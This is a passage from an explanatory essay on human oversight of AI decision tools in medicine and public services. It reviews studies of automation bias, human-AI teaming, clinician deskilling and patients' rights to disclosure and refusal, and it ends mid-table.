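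An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, does have a control group. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o recommendations without planted errors. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Using the recommendations was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted them.

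The physicians with clean advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases. Those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent and put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent. These averages cover all six cases, but only three of the flawed group's cases had planted errors, so the drop in those three was presumably about twice as large. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in roughly 62 per cent of the cases with planted errors. They either resisted much of the bad advice or never looked at it.

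The trial had no group without AI, though, so the adjusted gap of 14 percentage points on the main measure reflects both the wrong advice that one group received and the correct advice it didn't get. Some physicians might have missed the same diagnoses on their own.

The best-known figures come from a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which doctors use to record how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had suggested the ratings, but the system was simulated, as *Augmentation or erosion?* explains. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

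| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong after a wrong suggestion. This experiment, too, compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

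Bad advice can mislead doctors even when they don't think it comes from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment led by Susanne Gaube in which people wrote all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI output. Inaccurate advice made participants less accurate whether or not it was labelled as AI output. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be the ordinary tendency to give weight to a second opinion.

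### Are people and AI better together?

Even if wrong advice misleads people, people and AI might still make better decisions together than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined, and together they provided 370 comparisons.

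On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. Chanda's physicians fit this pattern. A vendor can truthfully advertise the first result, but the second matters more to a hospital that wants the fewest errors.

The losses came mainly from tasks that the AI did better than people. Someone who is worse at a task than the software is usually also worse at judging which of its answers to reject, so they accept some wrong answers and override some right ones. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the software was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people with the software 69 per cent. When people were better at the task, the combination tended to do better than either alone. In classifying images of birds, people were right 81 per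 cent of the time and the software 73 per cent, but people with the software reached 90 per cent because they knew enough about birds to recognise when its answer was better.

Combinations of humans and AI also did relatively better at creating things, such as text or images, than at making decisions, where they lost on average. Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creative tasks, so that finding is less certain. The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the work predates current language models, so a hospital can't use the average to predict how its own doctors will do with its own software.

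The results of later medical trials look similar. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that physicians with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than physicians with conventional resources, even though GPT-4 did very well by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two more randomised trials in which physicians did better with a language model than without one, but not clearly better than the model alone.

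These experiments are not enough to conclude that hospitals should leave the doctor out. In most of them, the software received a case summary for which someone had already asked the patient the right questions, examined him and left out irrelevant details. In a clinic, the doctor usually does this.

### Child-welfare screeners and judges

The best counterexample to Green's doubts about human checking comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county to report that a child may be at risk, a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, software has given screeners a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that estimates how likely the child is to end up in care. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

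A technical fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so some scores were too high and others too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners had changed their decisions when the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

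This is good evidence that experienced staff can notice errors in ordinary work. It doesn't show that they caught most of them, or that children were safer. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the software should have displayed, and a correctly calculated score can still be a poor prediction. A later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), found that the gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children was 9 per cent with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 per cent with the scores alone.

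Judges' overrides of algorithmic recommendations are hard to assess because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang dealt with this by comparing judges who differed in leniency but received similar cases. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

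However, a judge who overrides a score isn't always trying to make a better prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that Virginia judges sentenced young defendants leniently despite their high risk scores. Young people do reoffend more often, so an analyst who counts only reoffending would add these sentences to *f*. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less culpable, so the judges may have been lenient without misjudging the risk.

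The algorithm isn't always the better predictor either. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Wisconsin that randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk assessment before setting bail. The assessment didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate, but following it automatically would have made them worse.

### Why the results differ

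Call screeners had heard the caller's account, while the software's score came only from administrative records. Someone with access to the file could also notice this kind of error, because a low score looks odd for a family with a long history of serious reports. By contrast, a judge who overrides a bail recommendation has to predict what a stranger will do in the coming months, and nothing in the file can settle that.

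Medical decisions include both kinds of task. The oncologist who could look up the date of a kidney test is in much the same position as the screener, but when she has to decide whether the tool has overestimated a patient's chance of surviving five years, she is closer to the judge. Experiments with written cases also take away a doctor's main advantage, because she sees only what the researchers put on the page and can't examine the patient or ring his daughter. They probably underestimate what doctors contribute when they know the patient.

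The frequency of errors also differs widely between studies. Half of the recommendations in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial were wrong, and 30 per cent of the main set in the mammography experiment were wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 per cent. Pathologists who work with such a system see long runs of correct predictions.

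Frequent errors might make doctors more alert, in which case the experiments would overstate how well reviewers do in practice. Research on visual search supports this. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Checking recommendations is a different task, but the pressure to stop looking is similar. Rare errors still do less damage in total, so a service may be safer with a reviewer who misses most of a good system's few errors than with one who catches half of a bad system's many errors.

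Unlike a doctor at work, a doctor in an experiment knows that no patient will suffer, which may make her careless, but she also has time to concentrate. Evidence from real consultations is mixed. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) identified 115 harmful recommendations in a sample of 1,469 visits to Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. Clinicians wholly or partly adopted 67 of them. Cardiologists in another trial seem to have done better. According to *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, they mostly identified information the software had made up, and reported clinically significant cases in 6.5 per cent of its responses. But doctors can report only the errors they notice, so this figure may be too low.

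When physicians see the AI's answer may explain some of the remaining variation. Chanda's physicians committed to an answer before they saw the software's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI suggestions if they saw them before forming their own view.

### Which studies can show harm to patients

Experiments with written cases, actors or old images can show that doctors would have made a dangerous decision, but not that a patient came to harm, because nobody receives the treatment. Researchers can ethically plant errors only in these experiments, so most of what we know about *d* comes from studies that can't measure injuries.

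Reviews of real records can reveal that a clinician adopted harmful advice, and researchers can then check what happened to the patient. Agweyu and colleagues did this and found no adverse outcomes. But patients who die or go elsewhere can be hard to trace, and without a comparison group, researchers will struggle to tell what the clinician would have done without the advice. Field data such as Allegheny's show whether staff departed from wrong scores, but they can also miss outcomes. If the county doesn't investigate a family, it may never learn whether the child was safe.

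The most direct way to measure harm is to randomly assign real patients to care with or without the software and follow them. Such trials have to be large. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, doctors miss half of those errors, and one missed error in ten causes serious harm, then one patient in 1,000 would be seriously harmed. In a trial with 5,000 patients in each group, the expected number in the software group would be five, too few to distinguish from the harm that happens anyway.

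Even very large trials normally compare doctors who have the software with doctors who don't. Such a trial can show whether patients do better with the tool, but not how much the doctor's check contributes. To isolate the check, researchers would have to let the software act unreviewed for some patients, and an ethics committee would want strong evidence of safety before agreeing. MASAI could test a milder version, removing one human reader, because breast screening normally has two. Chemotherapy orders normally involve only one oncologist, so a hospital will probably have to judge the oncologist's check by testing how many errors he or she catches.

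## What conditions make a human check effective?

If a test shows that an oncologist misses most of the tool's mistakes, her hospital has to find out why. She may not know that the tool accepts old kidney results, or she may know but not have time to check how old they are. Telling her to be more careful would not fix either problem.

In a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for a clinician's judgment to protect patients: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge its recommendations, and the practical ability to intervene. They want institutions to provide for these conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement.

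Their list leaves out motivation. A similar list by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on, adds that the reviewer must want to do the job properly and must be in a fit state to do it (not exhausted or drunk, for example).

### How an air traffic controller checks the software

Gaube and colleagues break oversight into four steps and apply them to air traffic control, among other fields. Controllers use software that predicts the paths of aircraft, warns of collisions and recommends new routes. One known failure is that the software solves one conflict and creates another. Suppose it warns that two aircraft will pass too close together and recommends that one of them climb, which would put it in the path of a third. The controller's check goes like this:

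1. Monitoring: she has to spot the problem. The third aircraft's path must reach her screen in time, she must notice it, and she must understand what it means. A late update, a cluttered screen or a habit of dismissing warnings as false alarms could each defeat her.
2. Assessing the risk: she judges how serious the problem is and how long she has. She takes into account how reliable the software has been lately, how confident she is in her own reading, and how busy she is.
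3. Deciding: she can accept the recommendation, change it (a smaller climb, perhaps), or override it and choose a route herself. She can also ask the pilots or her supervisor. If the fault looks serious, she can switch that function off and work manually.
4. Intervening: she needs the authority to redirect the aircraft, the skill to work out a safe route, and enough time for the pilot to fly it. Nobody can pause an aircraft while she thinks.

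Then she starts monitoring again, because her own instruction may have caused a new conflict.

The four conditions correspond roughly to these steps. Knowledge matters most for monitoring, time for assessing the risk, authority for deciding, and practical ability for intervening. For example, a controller who notices the third aircraft can't protect anyone without the authority to depart from the software's route.

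Air traffic controllers also get help that few hospitals offer. A supervisor watches how much traffic each controller is handling and can split a busy sector between two people. The system logs every action, so engineers can replay an incident and find the cause. Even so, Gaube and colleagues list heavy workload and an unclear division of responsibilities between controller and supervisor as ways oversight can fail. They developed the framework at a research seminar and applied it on paper to four fields. They did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors, so evidence on the four conditions has to come from other sources.

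### Knowledge of the system

To check an AI tool's advice, an oncologist needs to know what the tool is for, which data it uses and where it tends to fail. One sentence from the hospital, such as "the tool does not check the date of kidney tests", may help her more than a general course on machine learning.

Developers often try to supply this knowledge through explanations of why the software reached a particular output. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues tested such explanations on 457 American hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from one that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients over a certain age. Some clinicians also saw an image that highlighted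 the parts of the chest X-ray behind each prediction. For the biased model, the image highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how far their accuracy moved from there, in percentage points:

| Predictions from | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| The biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

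When the model was biased, the explanations gave clinicians on-screen evidence that it was relying on the wrong area. Even so, the explanations helped only slightly, and the difference could be due to chance.

Explanations can also increase over-reliance. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews or answer law school admission test questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

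*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check than the maze was to solve. If checking is nearly as much work as doing the task, people tend not to bother. For an oncologist checking a dose recommended by an AI, "dose based on kidney test of 3 March last year" is a useful explanation because she can compare it with the record in seconds. A chart of how heavily the model weighs kidney function is less useful because it would look much the same whether the test was old or new.

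Software can also display how uncertain its advice is. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy asked participants to predict whether other people earned more than a certain income. Participants who saw the software's confidence relied on it more when that confidence was high, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge that the software lacks. This may be why physicians did better with reliability cues in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, where they could draw on their medical training. The confidence figure also has to be accurate. For example, a tool that uses last year's kidney result may report 95 per cent confidence in the wrong dose.

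Training is the usual way to address a lack of knowledge, but a course alone may not be enough. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still did much worse when the advice contained errors. People seem to learn more from seeing the software fail. For *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked the software's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The experiment was small and can't show how long the habit would last at work. A hospital could use the same method by planting errors in practice cases, though staff would need time to write good errors and work through the cases.

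### Time to assess the output

In *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh (2026) argues that clinicians work under constraints that keep them from seriously questioning the software, so their review mostly serves to reassure. In *The Effect of Faster Reporting Speed for Imaging Studies on the Number of Misses and Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of haste by having five radiologists read some CT scans at their normal speed and others about twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60. The radiologists weren't checking software, but checking it properly also requires reading the scan.

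This suggests that an institution should limit how many cases each reviewer gets. But a hospital that halves the number of cases per reviewer must either have twice as many reviewers or accept a longer wait.

Reviewers who are short of time also have to choose what to look at. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student test answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make, or concentrating on borderline grades. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors.

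Afterwards the participants said it would have helped to have a clear account of their job, insight into how the AI graded, a sense of contributing, and contact with other reviewers and with the AI. In a second session they drew screens that might provide these things. Faas and colleagues combined the results with a theory of what makes work satisfying and derived twelve considerations for designers. The workshops are good evidence of what reviewers want, but they did not test whether the new screens would help anyone find more wrong grades. Selective checking also depends on knowing where the system fails, because reviewers would miss an unexpected error in an ordinary-looking test.

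Some designs try to make people use the time they have, for example by having them judge a case before they see the AI's advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who first recorded their own findings from an X-ray were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not lengthen the task. In the formula for review, judging first may raise both the share of errors that reviewers correct, *d*, and the share of good advice that they spoil, *f*. A hospital might therefore gain from it if its tool is mediocre but could lose if the tool is excellent.

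*To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, compared several ways to make people reflect before agreeing with an AI. The 199 participants chose healthier substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to request it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. They helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

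Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. A hospital that chose an interface by asking doctors which they liked could therefore end up with the least effective one. The doctors' objections would still be reasonable, because a compulsory wait of 30 seconds on each of 200 recommendations adds an hour and 40 minutes to a shift, and many people will have stopped paying attention by the hundredth prompt.

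### Authority to challenge it

Nearly every institution gives the reviewer formal authority to disagree. From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system* (2019) by the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. Clerks lacked time, and some feared repercussions from their supervisors.

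The clerks may have been right to override the system so rarely, but fear of a supervisor is a bad reason to agree. An institution therefore has to look at whether disagreeing takes more effort or carries more risk than agreeing. If the oncologist can accept a regimen with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the hospital has made accepting easier. The risk of liability that Toro-Tobon describes makes rejection harder still. Targets can also discourage rejection, and Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity goals that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

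In high-risk cases, the hospital could ask doctors for a short reason whether they accept or override the advice, or give them a colleague to call who can confirm an override. It also has to decide who is responsible for objecting. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to software that assesses job applicants, they found that two people shared the oversight role, so each might leave a problem to the other. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that institutions specify who reviews a decision, when, with what information, with what power to reverse it, and how they record the review.

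There is much less experimental evidence on authority than on explanations or prompts. The closest evidence comes from Penda's coaching and rankings in Kenya, but these encouraged clinicians to act on the software's warnings. A clinic that wanted clinicians to question the software would need different incentives. Authority without better information can also do harm. Most of the judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it.

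### The practical ability to intervene, and to work without the system

A reviewer who knows that the advice is wrong needs a way to act on that knowledge. In Google's study of g-AMIE, reviewing physicians complained that they couldn't contact the patient directly. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a better arrangement for software that rules out prostate cancer on MRI scans. The software sends scans with uncertain results to manual review. Users can also override the software and send a scan to a radiologist if, for example, the image is poor or doesn't match the output. This arrangement requires a radiologist with time to read the extra scans.

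*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable. An oncologist who rejects the tool's regimen has to choose one herself, and she may have had little recent practice.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on factories and aircraft. Engineers automate a task because they consider the human operator unreliable. They then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, and expect her to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. She has to take over when something unusual has happened, but automation has removed the daily practice that would have prepared her. Monitoring doesn't replace that practice, since even a motivated person can't watch closely for much more than half an hour if almost nothing happens.

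A lack of manual skill among operators can take years to appear, because the first people to monitor an automated system have usually done the job by hand and their successors haven't. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator.

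The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres introduced AI software that spots adenomas at the end of 2021, and from then on, according to Scimex, chance determined whether a colonoscopy used it. The researchers compared the colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software was introduced. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

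Before the doctors had the software, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Once they had it, they found one in 145 of 648 colonoscopies performed without it (22.4 per cent). The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for other factors.

If AI caused the fall, experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months. But the study compared different patients before and after, and it did not randomly assign centres to adopt the software or wait. *Augmentation or erosion?* points to possible changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and trends unrelated to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted when the study appeared that the total number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier. The Hospitalist reports that the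 fall was larger in centres that started with higher rates. The researchers saw this as a sign that even skilled doctors are susceptible, but unusually high rates also tend to fall back by chance.

Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but looked less carefully on days without the software because they had got used to its help. Regular practice without AI should help doctors who have lost skill, while those who have only become less attentive may recover once somebody shows them their detection rates.

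Beginners might be affected differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. But the study covered only six doctors and used existing records. A hospital can't tell from these two studies whether its own staff will lose skill, so it would be sensible to keep measuring how they perform without the software.

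### Price's proposal

All of these measures take time, staff or money, and many hospitals are short of all three. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), W. Nicholson Price, who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*, argues that doctors and other providers are poorly prepared for the oversight job that regulators and hospitals leave to them. He concludes that medicine should rely less on clinicians to oversee AI.

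The person checking an AI system's advice also cannot see some of its faults. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes one of Price's examples, an algorithm that detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere. It had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease, which a doctor seeing one patient would have little chance of discovering.

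For now, Price wants hospitals and regulators to give clinicians narrow, defined tasks and support them with training and monitoring. In an interview with Michigan Law, he distinguishes explaining a result kindly to a patient from checking that the result is accurate. A hospital that asks a doctor only to explain results shouldn't count her as a check on accuracy.

In the longer run, Price wants AI systems that are safe where no skilled reviewer is available. Software that screens for eye disease is no use in a town without an ophthalmologist if an ophthalmologist must confirm every answer, yet such towns need it most. He wants the FDA and medical organisations to test such systems with minimal clinical oversight before they reach the market. Once the systems are on the market, experts would check random samples of their output.

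One objection to ending clinicians' review of individual cases is that it removes the last independent check before a wrong recommendation reaches a patient. A sampling audit reveals a recurring fault only after it has affected some patients. Price's later work supports this concern. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price (2026) writes that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed, and that problems such as worse performance for particular groups don't fit the regular reporting channels. Without clinicians looking at individual cases, even fewer people could notice these problems. AMIA takes the opposite position to Price and wants more human oversight as the risk of harm rises.

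How much patients would lose without the human check depends on how good it was. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) is named for the practice of advertising a human in the loop to make a system look safe. Removing a reviewer who never had time to open the record takes away very little protection. The town without an ophthalmologist had no check to remove, so the fair comparison is with no eye examination at all. The objection is much stronger in a cancer hospital, where an oncologist with ten minutes and the full record might well catch the old kidney result.

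Price's short-term advice could also make his long-term plan riskier. Oncologists who only explain the tool's regimens to patients will get less practice at choosing regimens and, if Bainbridge is right, would struggle to take over when the tool failed. Before a hospital narrows their role, it should decide who will treat patients when the tool is down and how those people will maintain their skills.

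## What must the people affected be told, and what can they refuse?

The man with bowel cancer doesn't know whether his oncologist spent ten minutes or thirty seconds checking his record, and he may not know that software proposed his treatment. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) found that 16 per cent of American adults said a doctor or other provider had used AI in their care, 37 per cent said none had, and 46 per cent weren't sure.

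His hospital could involve him in several ways, and they give him very different powers:

| Arrangement | What the hospital does | What the patient can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | States on its website or admission form that it uses AI | Ask questions, or look for another hospital | He doesn't learn whether AI played a part in his own care |
| Notice at the point of use | Has the oncologist tell him that software proposed this regimen | Ask whether she agrees with it and why | He can't stop the hospital from using it |
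| Consent | Asks him before it runs the tool on his record | Say yes or no in advance | A refusal helps only if someone can plan his treatment without the tool |
| Opt-out | Runs the tool unless he objects | Object | He has to know about the tool and speak up in time |
| Explanation or reconsideration afterwards | Gives him reasons, or has a person decide again | Challenge the result | The first decision may already have done harm |

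The last arrangement is more useful when the decision can be undone. A woman who loses a benefit because of an outdated record can get it back, with arrears, once someone reviews her case, but explaining an overdose to a patient afterwards doesn't reverse it.

Refusing the tool also differs from refusing the treatment. The man can refuse chemotherapy for any reason, including distrust of the software behind it. But *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, which looks at British law, finds it less clear that he could stop a laboratory from using AI to analyse a slide of his tumour. The law has traditionally let professionals decide how they process samples and which tests they run.

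### When does a doctor have to mention the software?

Doctors must tell patients about the benefits and risks of a proposed treatment and about the alternatives. As *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains, some American states require doctors to disclose what a reasonable physician would in the same circumstances, while others require them to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider significant. If oncologists don't generally mention their software, the man has little to complain about under the first standard. He has a better argument under the second, since many patients say they want to know.

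In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen describes a doctor who recommends prostate surgery to a patient and properly explains its risks, but doesn't mention that an AI system helped her reach the recommendation. Cohen concludes that she would generally not be liable for leaving this out. Informed consent concerns what the treatment may do to the patient. It has never required a doctor to list the lectures, journal articles and past patients that shaped her opinion, and an AI system is arguably another such influence.

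*Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) identifies four situations in which a court might require more disclosure: the patient asks, the system is especially opaque, it plays an outsized part in the decision, or the hospital uses it to cut costs rather than improve care. Even in these situations, Cohen isn't certain that courts would extend the duty. The last situation has the clearest precedent. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court held that a doctor had to disclose his financial interest in research on a patient's cells. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke, another legal scholar, likewise says that there is little case law and that current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

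Under Cohen's third exception, the less a doctor contributed to a decision, the greater her duty would be to tell patients about the software. The doctor who approved 200 recommendations without reading them would owe her patients the fullest disclosure, but she is probably also the least likely to tell them.

Ordinary consent can also fail even when no one hides the software. If the tool shows the oncologist one regimen and she presents it as the only option, the man never hears about a drug with fewer side effects. She would owe him that information even if she had not used the tool. *Artificial intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent* (Cohen and Slottje, 2024) suggests building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together. This patient would benefit more from discussing the other drug than from learning the software's name.

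### Should disclosure depend on the risk?

Doctors already use many decision aids without telling patients, such as automatic readers of heart tracings and simple risk calculators. Mello, Char and Xu (2025), in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, ask whether AI should be treated the same way. They warn that telling patients about every tool is impractical and could overwhelm them and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*. They propose basing the level of disclosure on the risk of harm and on whether the patient can act on the information.

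On this approach, a hospital doesn't have to tell the man about software that schedules pharmacy deliveries. It should tell him about the chemotherapy tool, because a wrong dose could kill him and he has time to ask questions or see another oncologist. If he later arrives unconscious with sepsis, the risk is just as high, but he can't act on a notice, so the hospital has to protect him by testing the tool that advises on his treatment.

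Under the second factor, a hospital that stops offering care without AI could argue that it has less to tell its patients, because they are less able to act on the information. But a patient who can't refuse a tool can still benefit from knowing about it. He might mention that he had a kidney test last week, or know what to ask for if he later complains.

In *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm give three reasons why patients should be able to withdraw from AI involvement. Software may disrupt the way physicians help patients work out what they value and act on it. AI systems can be biased and hard to understand. Patients may also reasonably worry about AI's long-term effects on health care and society. In *The need for patient rights in AI-driven healthcare* (2025), Ploug, Holm and three colleagues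 argue that risk-based regulation such as the EU's AI Act is not enough without patient rights to consent, to a second opinion and to refusal.

If trials showed that the chemotherapy tool almost never errs, Mello's approach would require less of the oncologist, because the risk would be lower. But Ploug and Holm would still let the man refuse, just as he can refuse an operation that nearly always succeeds.

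*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) doubts that autonomy extends this far, because patients have strong claims over what doctors do to their bodies and data but weaker ones over the aids doctors use to think. It suggests asking what a refusal is meant to protect. A patient has a good case if his record would go to an outside company, if human oversight is too weak, or if nobody has tested the tool on people like him. This seems the best way to handle most refusals, though it leaves out Ploug and Holm's third reason, worry about the future of medicine. One patient's refusal does little about that future, and giving the public a say in which tools hospitals adopt is a better way to address the worry.

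Refusals also take up other people's time. If a woman in a Swedish-style screening programme doesn't want software to score her mammogram, two radiologists may have to read it instead of one. A service can handle a few such requests, but if a third of women refused, the others would wait longer.

### What patients say they want

Surveys consistently find that most people want to be told when AI is used. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Platt, Nong and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,021 American adults in 2023, after showing them a video about AI in medicine. They asked how true it was that being notified about AI in their care was important. "Very true", the strongest of four answers, was chosen by 62.7 per cent, and 4.8 per cent chose "not at all true". An earlier study using the same scale found a weaker desire for notice about the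 use of people's health information or tissue samples.

McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, surveyed 226 outpatients who were about to have a CT or MRI scan at one centre in Alabama. Of these patients, 90.3 per cent wanted to know if AI was applied to their images, and 91.1 per cent thought patients should have a right to opt out even if doctors believed the AI was helpful. If a doctor disagreed with the AI, 90.5 per cent wanted the report to explain why.

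These percentages should be treated with some caution because the researchers didn't record how many people declined to take part, so those who cared about the subject may be overrepresented. The wording also favoured one side, since the possible answers on opting out were that patients "deserve the right", that they "don't need" it, or "unsure". And 67.4 per cent of participants said they knew little or nothing about AI in medicine.

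Later polls asked about human review. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 about eight tasks, including these five:

| Task | Open to AI on its own | Open if a human does a final review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26% | 52% | 12% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
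| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

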